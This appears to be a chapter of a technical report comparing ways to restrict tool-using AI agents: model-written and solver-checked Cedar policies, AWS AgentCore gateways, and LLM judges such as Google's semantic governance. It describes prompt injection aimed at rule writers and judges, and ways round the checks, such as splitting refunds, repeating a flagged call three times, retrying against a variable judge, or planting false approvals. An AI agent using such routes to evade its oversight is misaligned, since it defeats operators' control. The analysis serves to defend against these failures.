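It seems circular to trust a language model to write the rules if developers don't trust one to act safely. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Tsai and Bagdasarian's design, arguing that the design undermines its own guarantees by assuming the rule writer is safe.

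Tiffany and colleagues reply that the two models face different risks. The rule writer receives the request and the tool documentation but no untrusted text, so an attacker cannot reach it. It also only has to translate one request into rules, while the agent may stray from its task over dozens of steps. They compare this arrangement to a conventional program that works out which privileges it needs from the user's command and gives up the rest before reading data from the network.

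Having a language model write rules for each task is a good defense against prompt injection if the rule writer's sources are trustworthy. An attacker who publishes a tool also writes the documentation that the rule writer reads. Sapien assumes that tools behave as documented. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an email address can be long enough to hold an instruction, and they leave the developer to decide which addresses to trust.

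Progent's updates are more exposed to attack because the model that proposes them reads the results of tool calls. Shi and colleagues planted text aimed at that model, such as a reminder to "permit tools or arguments", and again approved every wider policy automatically. Attack success rose only slightly. In normal use, a person might have to decide whether to approve a wider policy, but users of coding agents approve nearly all the permission prompts they see. Progent would at least prompt users less often, since only 6% of its updates needed approval.

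Isolation does not help when the user's request is vague or mistaken. "Handle my inbox" could justify almost any action on email, so the rules have to be broad. If the user says "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains messages from two Bobs, the rules may allow a reply to either, even if an attacker controls one of them. If the user names the wrong file to delete, the rules correctly permit the deletion. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could detect ambiguous requests and ask the user to clarify before it writes the rules.

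The rule writer can also make mistakes when there is no attacker. In one AgentDojo policy, it misnamed a parameter, which left the real parameter unrestricted. Software could catch this by comparing the policy with the tool's list of parameters, much as the *NOMOS* compiler does.

Misunderstandings are harder to detect. In each of Sapien's test runs, the same model acted as the agent and wrote the rules, so if it misread the request, the agent could take a wrong action that the rules allowed. Using different models for the two jobs would make shared mistakes less likely but not impossible.

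Rules for a single task are also difficult to test beforehand. A developer can replay recorded calls against the airline's rules and correct them before any customer is affected, but a policy written for one request doesn't exist until the user makes that request. The same request may also produce different rules the next time. When Yu, Kim and Choi compiled the same travel policy twice, only one version would have stopped a planted calendar event. They could compare the two files before choosing one, but a Sapien user would have to read new Python conditions for every request, which would defeat the purpose of an assistant that works on its own.

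## Access policies written by a model and checked by a solver

Replaying recorded calls tests a rule only on those calls. If the rules are written in a simple enough language, a program called a solver can check them against every possible request. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), was designed to be checked this way, and several research groups now have language models write Cedar policies for a solver to check. The solver finds errors in policies that compile and look right. But it needs a correct statement of what the policy should allow, and in most of the experiments a language model also wrote that statement.

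### A payment at midnight

A Cedar request names a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context, such as the time of day. A policy consists of permit and forbid rules. Cedar denies a request unless at least one permit rule applies, and a forbid rule overrides any permit, so the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision. A schema lists the types, attributes and actions that rules may mention, and a validator rejects rules that use anything else.

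Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give an example about paying invoices. Finance managers may issue payments only during business hours and only for approved invoices, but they don't need the approval if they are on the company's network. A shortened version of a natural-looking policy is:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { principal.financeManager && context.businessHours
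       && resource.approved };

permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { principal.financeManager && context.officeNetwork };
```

Both rules are valid, and the second reads like the exception in the requirement. But it omits business hours, so a manager on the company's network can pay any invoice at midnight. One more rule fixes the error:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
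unless { context.businessHours };
```

Such errors are common. Zhou and colleagues gave two frontier models 375 requirements, each with its schema, and had them write one policy per requirement. A solver then ran a set of checks on each policy, some for access it wrongly allowed and others for access it wrongly denied.

| | Valid Cedar | Passed every check | Failed "allows too much" checks | Failed "allows too little" checks |
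|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% | 35.7% | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% | 39.6% | 12.4% |

Passing every check is a strict standard because each requirement has almost eight checks on average. Both models passed about 70% of the individual checks. A model also wrote the checks, so some failures may reflect a different reading of an ambiguous requirement. Still, both models wrote policies that were too permissive more often than too restrictive, and being too permissive is usually more dangerous.

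### Comparing two policies over every request

Cedar's symbolic compiler translates policies into logical formulas that a solver can compare. Let $\text{sem}(P)$ be the set of requests that policy $P$ permits. To find out whether $P$ permits anything that $Q$ denies, the solver searches for a request that belongs to the first set but not the second:

$$\text{sem}(P) \subseteq \text{sem}(Q) \iff \text{no request } r \text{ satisfies } r \in \text{sem}(P) \text{ and } r \notin \text{sem}(Q)$$

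If the solver finds such a request, it returns the request as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the result holds for all requests. Two policies are equivalent if each permits every request the other permits, even if they are written differently.

The payment policy depends on four yes-or-no facts: whether the person is a finance manager ($M$), whether it is business hours ($H$), whether the invoice has approval ($A$) and whether the request comes from the company's network ($N$). The faulty policy permits $(M \wedge H \wedge A) \vee (M \wedge N)$, while the requirement permits only $M \wedge H \wedge (A \vee N)$. They differ when $M \wedge N \wedge \neg H$, which covers two of the 16 combinations, so a few tests could easily miss the fault. A program could try all 16 here, but it could not try every amount, name and group in a larger policy. The solver analyzes the formulas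 instead. This works because Cedar's designers deliberately left out features, such as unrestricted loops, that would make the question impossible to settle in general.

But the comparison requires a policy already known to be correct, and a company that had one wouldn't need a model to write another.

### Building a target from small conditions

AutoCedar, a system from July 2026, builds a target for the comparison before any model writes the policy. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who shares an album online. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. Fans may stream tracks after release. Everything else is forbidden.

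1. A model proposes the schema in small pieces, such as the fact that each album has a band.
2. The model works out which actions each sentence limits and how the sentences combine. "The producer may also download any track" could let the producer download without belonging to the band, or it could restrict downloads to someone who is both. The word "also" suggests the first reading.
3. The model writes one short Cedar condition for each sentence, such as "the track is not under embargo". The solver rejects any condition that permits every request or none.
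4. A reviewer, who can be a person or another language model, approves or rejects each piece.
5. Ordinary software combines the approved conditions into floors, which contain requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow.

For each kind of request, such as downloads by users, let $L$ be the requests in the floors and $U$ the requests within the ceilings. A policy $P$ meets the target if the requests of that kind that it permits, $\text{sem}_q(P)$, satisfy

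$$L \subseteq \text{sem}_q(P) \subseteq U$$

For downloads, one floor covers band members and the other covers producers, both only for tracks that are not under embargo. The requirements forbid all other downloads, so the ceiling is the two floors combined. $L$ and $U$ are therefore the same, and the policy has to match them exactly. If a document doesn't make clear whether its list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer to clarify.

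A model then writes the policy from a plain-English summary of the target, and the solver checks it. The model gets up to 20 attempts by default and can't change the target.

### Tighten or loosen

If a policy fails a check because it allows more than a ceiling permits, AutoCedar prompts the model to tighten it and gives an example of a request the policy should have denied. If it fails because it denies something a floor requires it to allow, AutoCedar prompts the model to loosen it.

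As a demonstration, Vatsa and colleagues deleted the embargo rule from a correct policy. The solver found that a producer could now download an embargoed track, and the resulting message was to tighten the conditions. In a run on the requirements for CyberChair, an academic conference management system, the first policy stopped reviewers from reading reviews they had submitted. After a message to loosen the policy, the second version passed all 79 checks.

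The messages made a modest difference in a test on 100 tasks with ready-made targets. GPT-5.5 wrote a passing policy for 85 tasks in one attempt, for 94 when it could retry with the solver's raw output, and for all 100 with the full messages. Zhou and colleagues offer stronger evidence that the content of the feedback matters. A small model they had trained to write Cedar passed every check for 42.9% of requirements on its first attempt. After a second attempt, the figure was 45.3% when the model was told only that its policy had failed, and 64.0% when it was given the failed checks and counterexamples.

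Writing the final policy may be the easier part of the job. Vatsa and colleagues point out that software could join the floors AutoCedar calculates into a valid policy that passes every check. They keep the model because targets from other sources can require a search. For their own targets, the policy's correctness depends on whether the approved conditions are right.

### How often the policies were right

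Vatsa and colleagues compared AutoCedar with direct generation on 200 cases they created. For each case, software compiled a reference policy from a structured specification, and a language model rewrote the specification as a requirement in ordinary language. Both methods used GPT-6-Luna and received the correct schema. AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the reference in 178 cases, and the directly generated policy was equivalent in 132.

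Three of AutoCedar's failures were runs that produced no policy. In the other 19, the policy passed all of AutoCedar's checks but was wrong because the target it was checked against was wrong. In 16 of these cases the target required access that the reference policy denied, in two it ruled out access that the reference allowed, and in one it did both. Of the 197 policies that passed, 178 (about 90%) were right.

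These requirements were more explicit than those in most real documents. A second test used requirements for three systems, and each method had to write its own schema. The researchers derived 316 requests, with expected decisions, from other researchers' annotations of the documents. The table shows how many requests each method decided correctly out of those its schema could express.

| Requirements | Direct generation | AutoCedar |
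|---|---|---|
| Course registration (67 requests) | 42 of 47 | 58 of 58 |
| Conference management (41) | 16 of 17 | 31 of 31 |
| Healthcare (208) | 51 of 189 | 179 of 181 |
| All (316) | 109 of 253 | 268 of 270 |

AutoCedar's near-perfect score excludes 46 requests that its schema couldn't express. If those count as failures, AutoCedar scores about 85% and direct generation about 34%. Most of the gap comes from the healthcare documents, where the directly generated schema defined resources and actions too broadly to preserve distinctions the rules depended on. On the other two sets, direct generation decided about 91% of the expressible requests correctly.

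### When the target is wrong

If the reviewer approves a wrong condition, the solver certifies a wrong policy. Suppose the schema gives each user a role, and the condition for downloads is that the role equals "band member". Members of any band could then download the album. No later check would detect the error, because every check uses the same schema.

In the run that Vatsa and colleagues describe, the model avoided this mistake for the band but wrote `principal.isProducer` for the producer, which lets any producer download the tracks, even one who didn't work on the album. If a reviewer objects, AutoCedar sends only the rejected sentence back to the model, adds a producer to each album in the schema and keeps the other approvals. Software then recalculates the target, and the solver checks a new policy against the whole target.

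The target can also be incomplete. AutoCedar creates checks only for actions that the requirements allow or restrict. Cedar denies any other action by default, but if the model mistakenly adds a rule permitting one, no check rejects it.

A careful person might catch such errors, since a short condition next to its source sentence is easier to judge than a whole policy. But Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with human reviewers. They did ask 14 people to compare finished policies, and AutoCedar's were preferred in 82 of 98 judgements. That suggests the policies are readable, but it doesn't show that people would notice a wrong condition. Someone approving dozens of conditions may also become as inattentive as users approving a coding agent's permission prompts.

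### Tests written by a second model

Many applications have no requirements document. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore used the code, comments and documentation of 228 public software projects as evidence of who should have access. From this evidence, Claude Sonnet 5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a policy in each project's policy language without seeing the existing policy. The model then fixed any errors the language's validator reported. GPT-5.4 or GLM-5.2 read the same evidence and wrote tests, each consisting of a request and the expected decision.

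| Policy language | Valid after repair | Agreement with the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar (53 projects) | 99.1–100% | 82.0–86.5% |
| OpenFGA (75) | 100% | 98.2–99.6% |
| Rego (100) | 99.0–100% | 76.3–80.2% |

Nearly all the policies were valid, but that is weak evidence that their decisions are right. Agreement was highest for OpenFGA, where 82% of the tests depended on at most one condition. It was lower for Cedar and Rego, where more than a third of the tests depended on six or more.

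Mostofa and colleagues also compared the generated Cedar policies with the projects' own. Only 20 of the 53 projects had a fully valid policy that returned a decision for every test. On 1,450 requests from those 20 projects, the two policies agreed 83.9% of the time when DeepSeek wrote the generated one and 86.5% when Claude did. When they disagree, either could be wrong. The developers' policies aren't a reliable standard, since 55.7% of all the Cedar rules in the 53 projects failed validation.

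### Why agreement is weak evidence

A decision is either "allow" or "deny", so a policy and a test that are both wrong about a request always agree. Let $e_P$ be the share of tested requests that the policy gets wrong, $e_T$ the share of tests with a wrong expected decision, and $b$ the share where both are wrong. The share of disagreements is then

$$d = e_P + e_T - 2b$$

In *Reparo*'s best result for Cedar, $d$ was 13.5%. Two people reviewed 130 of the Cedar tests and judged 93.1% correct, so $e_T$ is roughly 6.9%. This gives $e_P = 6.6\% + 2b$. For the same agreement rate, the policy could therefore be wrong on anywhere from 6.6% of the requests, if it and the tests are never wrong about the same request, to 20.4%, if it is wrong wherever the tests are.

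Both models are likely to make the same errors when they read the same evidence. Using models from different companies reduces the risk that one favours its own work, but a comment can still mislead both. In a photo-sharing project, the developers' policy let one named user view an album. The generated policies let any logged-in user view it, and all 16 tests were consistent with them. Mostofa and colleagues regard this as a sensible generalisation, and the album's name, "DoePublicPhotos", supports that view. But only the application's owner can say whether the wider access was intended.

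The procedure also favours agreement between the tests and the policy, because after the first run a model rechecks the tests that disagreed with the policy but doesn't give the others the same scrutiny. Errors shared by a test and the policy therefore remain. In a bookstore project, one test expected the policy to deny a user access to a book, but a comment in the code granted that user an exception, so the model correctly changed the test. Each set of tests also exercised only 56–70% of the rules in the Cedar policies.

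Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) at Apple tied the tests even more closely to the rules in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*. Their system translates a sentence into a Rego rule and generates two test requests, one that the rule should allow and one that it should deny. If the rule allows the request it should deny, software changes the request until the rule denies it. Suppose the policy lets nurses read charts only during business hours, but the generated rule omits the hours. A test in which a nurse requests a chart at night would expose the error, but the repair step could change the nurse to a visitor, and the faulty rule would then pass.

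The system has separate safeguards for phrases such as "their own records" and for statuses such as "pending", but not yet for times of day. By these tests, it produced correct policies for 50.3% of 372 sentences, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt. Much of that gap arose because the single prompt often produced no policy. On the 77 sentences where both methods produced one, the system was correct on 90.9% and the single prompt on 74.0%. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to generate the tests independently to reduce correlated errors.

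A solver checks a policy against its target for every possible request, but a target written by a model can contain the same errors as the policy. Zhou and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3.5-9B on policies that had passed AutoCedar's checks. Its policies then passed every check for 46.9% of new requirements, a much higher share than the two frontier models achieved. They caution that the same pipeline produced both the training signal and the test checks, so the model may partly have learned the pipeline's interpretation of ambiguous sentences.

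### Plain-language rules at an agent's gateway

AWS already sells a service that applies Cedar to agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its full release on 3 March. A gateway checks each of the agent's tool calls against the company's policies before the call reaches the tool. Staff can write the policies in Cedar or describe them in plain English for the service to translate.

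Two sets of checks run before a policy goes live. During drafting, according to AWS documentation, the service validates the translated policy against the tools' schema and uses automated reasoning to check safety conditions. AWS explains that when someone attaches policies to a gateway, a solver-based analysis examines the whole set for conflicting or redundant policies and unintended results. If it finds such an error, the operation fails and the author receives a description of the problem. A company can also start in a mode that only logs decisions, which an AWS toolkit guide recommends for testing.

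Vatsa and colleagues point out that these checks look for general faults, such as rules that conflict or have no effect, and don't compare the policy with a reviewed target for each requirement. They say the same of *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which translates an agent's instructions and tool definitions into Cedar and revises the result until it passes a quality threshold.

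In an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a user named John should be allowed to process refunds of "$500 or less", but the policy's condition is `context.input.amount < 500`, so it denies a refund of exactly $500. A general check would not reject the policy, because it is valid and conflicts with nothing. Comparing it with a target like AutoCedar's would reveal the error if the target's condition were `<= 500`. If a model made the same mistake in the target, the solver would certify the policy.

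Cedar also evaluates each request separately, so an agent could get around the limit by splitting a $2,000 refund into five payments of $400. AWS has since added a second language for limits that depend on earlier actions. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists rate limits, required sequences of tool calls and limits on cumulative effects among them. Neither language covers calls that bypass the gateway, and the PocketOS agent's deletion command would have bypassed it.

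### A solver at every tool call

A rule layer can also run a solver while the agent works. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, did this for the airline in τ²-bench. Before each restricted call, GPT-4o extracts from the conversation the facts needed to apply the policy, such as when the customer booked. The solver Z3 then checks whether the call is compatible with the policy. If it isn't, the agent receives the conflicting conditions and may revise its plan up to three times.

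The researchers first tried to have a model translate the policy without help. Its first versions contained syntax errors. When the model could repair these, it produced 50 to 60 lines that omitted many essential conditions. An AWS tool then produced about 600 lines, which covered around 95% of the policy according to a judging model, but the rule on cancellations still amounted to this:

$$\text{booked within 24 hours} \Rightarrow \text{may cancel}$$

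For a booking made 13 days ago, the rule's condition is false, so the rule is satisfied whether or not the customer may cancel. Z3 allows a call if any consistent set of values permits it, so it could set "may cancel" to true and allow the cancellation. To prevent this, the rule also has to state that nobody may cancel outside the listed cases. Cedar avoids this mistake because it denies any request that no rule permits.

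Winston and colleagues concluded that a person has to review the translation, and they corrected the final version by hand. With the solver, 29% of the agent's database changes were invalid, down from about half. The agent also made fewer correct changes, and its overall success rate rose only slightly. It became more consistent, with its success rate falling by 26% when it had to complete a task four times instead of once, compared with 40% without the solver. These results may somewhat overstate the solver's benefit, because the researchers found some of the gaps in their rules by running the same benchmark.

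As with VeriGuard, the check is only as reliable as the facts a model extracts. If a customer gives a false booking date and GPT-4o records it, Z3 will approve a cancellation that the policy forbids.

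## A model as judge in place of fixed rules: Google's semantic governance policies

Google's semantic governance policies stay in plain English, and a language model judges each tool call an agent proposes against them. This avoids the errors a model can make when it translates a policy into fixed rules. The judge can consider things that no database records, such as what the user meant, but its verdicts can vary, and text in the conversation can influence them.

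The feature has been in public preview since 29 June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). In *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action*, Faisal (2026) dates the launch to November, when the feature drew wider coverage.

### From proposal to verdict

An administrator writes a rule and applies it to one of an agent's tools or to all of them. One of Google Cloud's examples is "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less." The check then works as follows:

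1. The agent sends the conversation to its model, which replies with a proposed tool call.
2. Agent Gateway, the Google service that carries the agent's traffic, intercepts the reply and looks up the rules for that agent.
3. The gateway sends the proposed call, the rules and the conversation to a policy engine, where the judge runs.
4. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. Both checks must pass.
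5. If either check fails, the engine replaces the call with a denial message, so the agent never receives the call.

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's example of a finance team's agent. The agent's one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses inside the company. The judge allows an email to the company's controller but blocks one to an outside investor, even though the user asked for it. Then the agent reads a planning document containing hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never requested it.

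The sample configuration in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* fails closed, meaning that it blocks whatever the policy engine can't check. Because the engine inspects the model's replies, a breakdown would probably cut the agent off from its model entirely, not just block risky calls.

Failing closed doesn't help with calls that never reach the engine. The gateway forwards traffic to the engine only if it matches a list of model addresses, so if an administrator adds a model provider and forgets to update the list, the engine never checks calls to that provider. The engine also can't evaluate streamed replies, which a model sends piece by piece, so both cases fall short of complete mediation.

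In Google Cloud's sample log, one verdict on a refund uses 1,859 tokens, the fragments of text that models process. At that rate, 10,000 verdicts would use about 18.6 million tokens. Verdicts in long conversations would use more because the judge reads the history. The guide gives no typical delay, but companies can measure their own in a dry run, where the engine logs its verdicts without blocking anything.

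### What a judge can decide

A judge can catch a permitted call that the user didn't ask for, such as a change to the wrong flight, because it can compare the call with the user's request. It can also decide whether a friend's birthday is a valid reason for an insurance claim, or whether an email faithfully summarises a document, if the document is in the conversation.

However, the judge has only the information it receives. Pogorelec quotes Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, who advises companies to put the facts a rule depends on, such as the date of the earnings release, in the agent's instructions. If the date changes and nobody updates the instructions, the judge will apply the old date. A fixed rule could instead look up the date in a database.

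Many of Google's examples don't need a judge. Google Cloud recommends that rules state exact limits and name the tool's parameters, and it warns against words such as "reasonable" or "expensive". One recommended rule lets an agent create servers only in two regions and for at most 72 hours. A few lines of code could check those limits from the call's arguments and would give the same answer every time. The judge's advantage here is that a compliance officer can write and change the rule without a programmer.

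### Retries, persuasion and delay

Sehrawat warns that verdicts "may vary", which matters most when an agent tries again after a refusal. Suppose the judge blocks a certain forbidden call with probability $p$, and its verdicts on repeated attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts gets through is

$$1 - p^k$$

With $p = 0.9$, this is 10% for one attempt and 41% for five. The risk from simple repetition is probably lower, because a judge that recognises a violation once will tend to recognise it again. But an agent may reword its call or add a justification. A fixed rule blocks the same call in the same state however often the agent repeats it.

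A user can also persuade a judge. In another of Google Cloud's examples, a rule forbids starting a marketing campaign without explicit approval from a manager. The judge first blocks the campaign because the conversation contains no approval. Then the user writes that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows it. Google presents this as the correct result, but the only evidence is the user's statement, so a user who lied would get the same verdict. A fixed rule could require an approval record that only the manager can create.

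Attackers can try the same thing with planted text. If the conversation includes a document that the agent has opened, it could contain a note telling the judge that the legal team has cleared the transfer. Google's finance rule covers some excuses by applying "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". Whoever writes such a rule has to think of the excuses in advance, whereas code that only compares an email address with a list can't be affected by any of them.

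Developers can reduce this risk by limiting what the judge reads or what it is asked. Claude Code's classifier isn't given the agent's explanations, and Sapien asks its judge only a narrow yes-or-no question. Google's check of the user's intent also helps. Companies have been able to turn this check off since October, but Google Cloud warns that doing so weakens protection against prompt injection.

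The third drawback is delay. Fixed rules add almost none, but when Yu, Kim and Choi rebuilt PolicyGuard, its judge made the average airline run 74% longer, even though it was called only about 1.4 times per conversation. Some of the extra time may have come from longer conversations after refusals.

*NOMOS* also notes that PolicyGuard's developers saw its quality fall when they replaced the model that checks the calls. A company that changes its judge should therefore retest its rules, even if nobody has edited them.

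### Three kinds of checker on the same cases

Faisal says Google plans to test its feature on AgentDojo. For now, the evidence on how judges compare with fixed rules comes from other systems.

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) studied tools that look harmless but contain malicious code. Their software collects evidence about each tool and turns it into facts, for example that the tool reads files or contacts a server. They gave the same facts to three checkers. One applied logic rules, one added up risk scores and compared them with thresholds, and one was a language model with the policy in its instructions.

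The first test had 20 scenarios in which an agent tried to use tools for a particular task. For instance, contacting a server is fine for a weather query, but not after another tool has read sensitive files. All three checkers were right every time, so the test can't show which is best. A checker that makes no mistakes in 20 cases could still have a true error rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The language model also had an easier task than Google's judge, because it didn't have to find the relevant facts in a long conversation.

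The content of the rules mattered more than the type of checker. Results got substantially worse when the researchers removed the rules about combinations of tools and about tools that behave differently from their descriptions.

The second test, about which tools to admit, used eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions with the same descriptions. At best, the logic rules were right 88% of the time, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.86 for rejections. If every verdict was either "admit" or "reject", these figures imply that the rules admitted all eight harmless tools and two of the malicious ones. Evidence from the tools' source code revealed more risks, but it also led the rules to reject more harmless tools with powerful functions.

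### Code for records, a model for the conversation

*Think Before You Act* (2026) combines the two kinds of check in a system called JevAct. Before the agent starts work, Claude Opus 4.6 turns the policy into Python code and a list of yes-or-no questions for each tool that changes something. The code checks whatever can be determined from the tool records, such as dates and amounts. The questions cover conditions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the user requested the change.

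A separate decision model called Kev answers the questions. It writes no text and instead returns a probability for each answer, all in a single pass. An answer counts as "no" only if

$$P(\text{yes}) \le 0.05$$

so Kev raises an objection only when it is confident. JevAct flags the call if the code finds a violation or if Kev's answers don't satisfy the policy. The agent then gets an explanation and can revise its proposal.

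Another check applies when the agent gives up and tries to transfer the customer to a person. Kev checks a list of troubleshooting steps, and if a necessary one is still open, JevAct sends the agent back once with a list of the open steps. If the agent gives up again, the transfer goes through without another check. A stricter monitor could block every early transfer, because "never give up before trying these steps" is a safety property.

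The researchers ran each task three times with and without JevAct.

| Benchmark | Agents | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company | 8 | All improved (average +16.0 points) | All improved (average +16.9 points) |
| Airline | 6 | 4 improved, 1 unchanged, 1 fell | 4 improved, 2 fell |
| BFCL | 9 | 4 improved, 5 fell | All improved (+0.1 to +9.6 points) |

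At the telephone company, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved all three times rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. Agents there mostly fail by giving up too early, so the check on giving up probably accounts for much of the gain. The researchers turned this check off for the airline because it had flagged 26% of transfers in otherwise successful conversations. They tested the whole system, including the extra chances to revise, so the results don't show how much the decision model contributes on its own.

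JevAct is also built to help agents finish tasks, not to stop a determined attacker. After it flags a database change twice, the agent's next proposal goes through without a check. An agent can therefore make a forbidden refund by proposing it three times, even if the code has found the violation in the records.

### One cancellation rule with a question for the judge

A common way to combine the two is to let fixed rules decide the clear cases and ask a judge about the rest. The airline's cancellation clause shows how this could work. The database can't settle whether the insurance covers the customer's reason, so the rule needs a third result besides "allow" and "block":

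```
def cancellation(booking):
    if booking.flight_already_flown:
        return BLOCK
    if (booking.age_in_hours <= 24 or booking.cancelled_by_airline
            or booking.cabin == "business"):
        return ALLOW
    if not booking.has_insurance:
        return BLOCK
    return ASK_JUDGE, "Does the insurance cover the customer's reason?"
```

Suppose the insurance covers illness, and four customers with economy tickets want to cancel before their first flight:

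| Customer | Fixed rule | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booked three hours ago | Allow | Not asked | Cancelled |
| Booked 13 days ago without insurance, claims to have booked today | Block | Not asked | Refused |
| Booked 13 days ago with insurance, friend's birthday | Ask | No | Refused |
| Booked 13 days ago with insurance, ill | Ask | Yes | Cancelled |

The second customer can't get a refund by persuading the judge, because the judge never receives the request. The judge runs only when the answer depends on the insurance, which also saves time and money. The third customer could lie about being ill, and the judge would probably accept the lie, but only someone who bought insurance could get a refund this way. If false claims became common, the airline could require a doctor's note and record whether it had received one, and the fixed rule could check that record.

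### When the verdicts disagree

Both checks can also apply to the same call, and then someone has to decide which verdict wins. If the violations are serious, a block from either check should stand. Let $A_R$ be the calls that the rules allow and $A_J$ those that the judge allows. The agent may then make only the calls in

$$A_R \cap A_J$$

Google Cloud states that semantic policies don't override access controls, so a judge that has been fooled can fail to stop a call but can't permit one that the access controls forbid. The gateway also has fixed rules, which can restrict an agent by tool name or web address, for example. AWS's AgentCore Policy, which also uses fixed rules, can check a tool's inputs as well, such as an amount.

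The drawback is that the false blocks add up. In the earlier example of 10,000 calls with 200 violations, the rules miss 20 violations and wrongly block 98 permitted calls. Suppose the judge has the error rates that Anthropic measured for its coding classifier, missing 17% of violations and blocking 0.4% of permitted calls, and that its errors are independent of the rules' errors.

| Arrangement | Violations carried out | Permitted calls blocked |
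|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 98 |
| Judge only | 34 | 39 |
| Either can block | 3 | 137 |
| Judge can overturn the rules' blocks | 51 | Fewer than 1 |

If the judge can overturn the rules, the system wrongly blocks about 136 fewer permitted calls than if either check can block, but it lets through about 47 more violations. Under these assumptions, a block from either check should stand if a violation does more than about three times as much harm as a false block. A payment to a thief meets that threshold, but a wrong seat change may not. Attackers strengthen the case for letting either check block, because they would write their text to mislead the judge, which would then miss more than 17% of their attempts.

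If the judge keeps approving calls that a rule blocks, the rule may be wrong. For example, the airline's basic-economy rule is too broad, so it refuses cabin upgrades that a judge would approve if it read the clause correctly. The developer can log such disagreements and correct the rule, which fixes the error for every later customer without letting the judge override the other rules.
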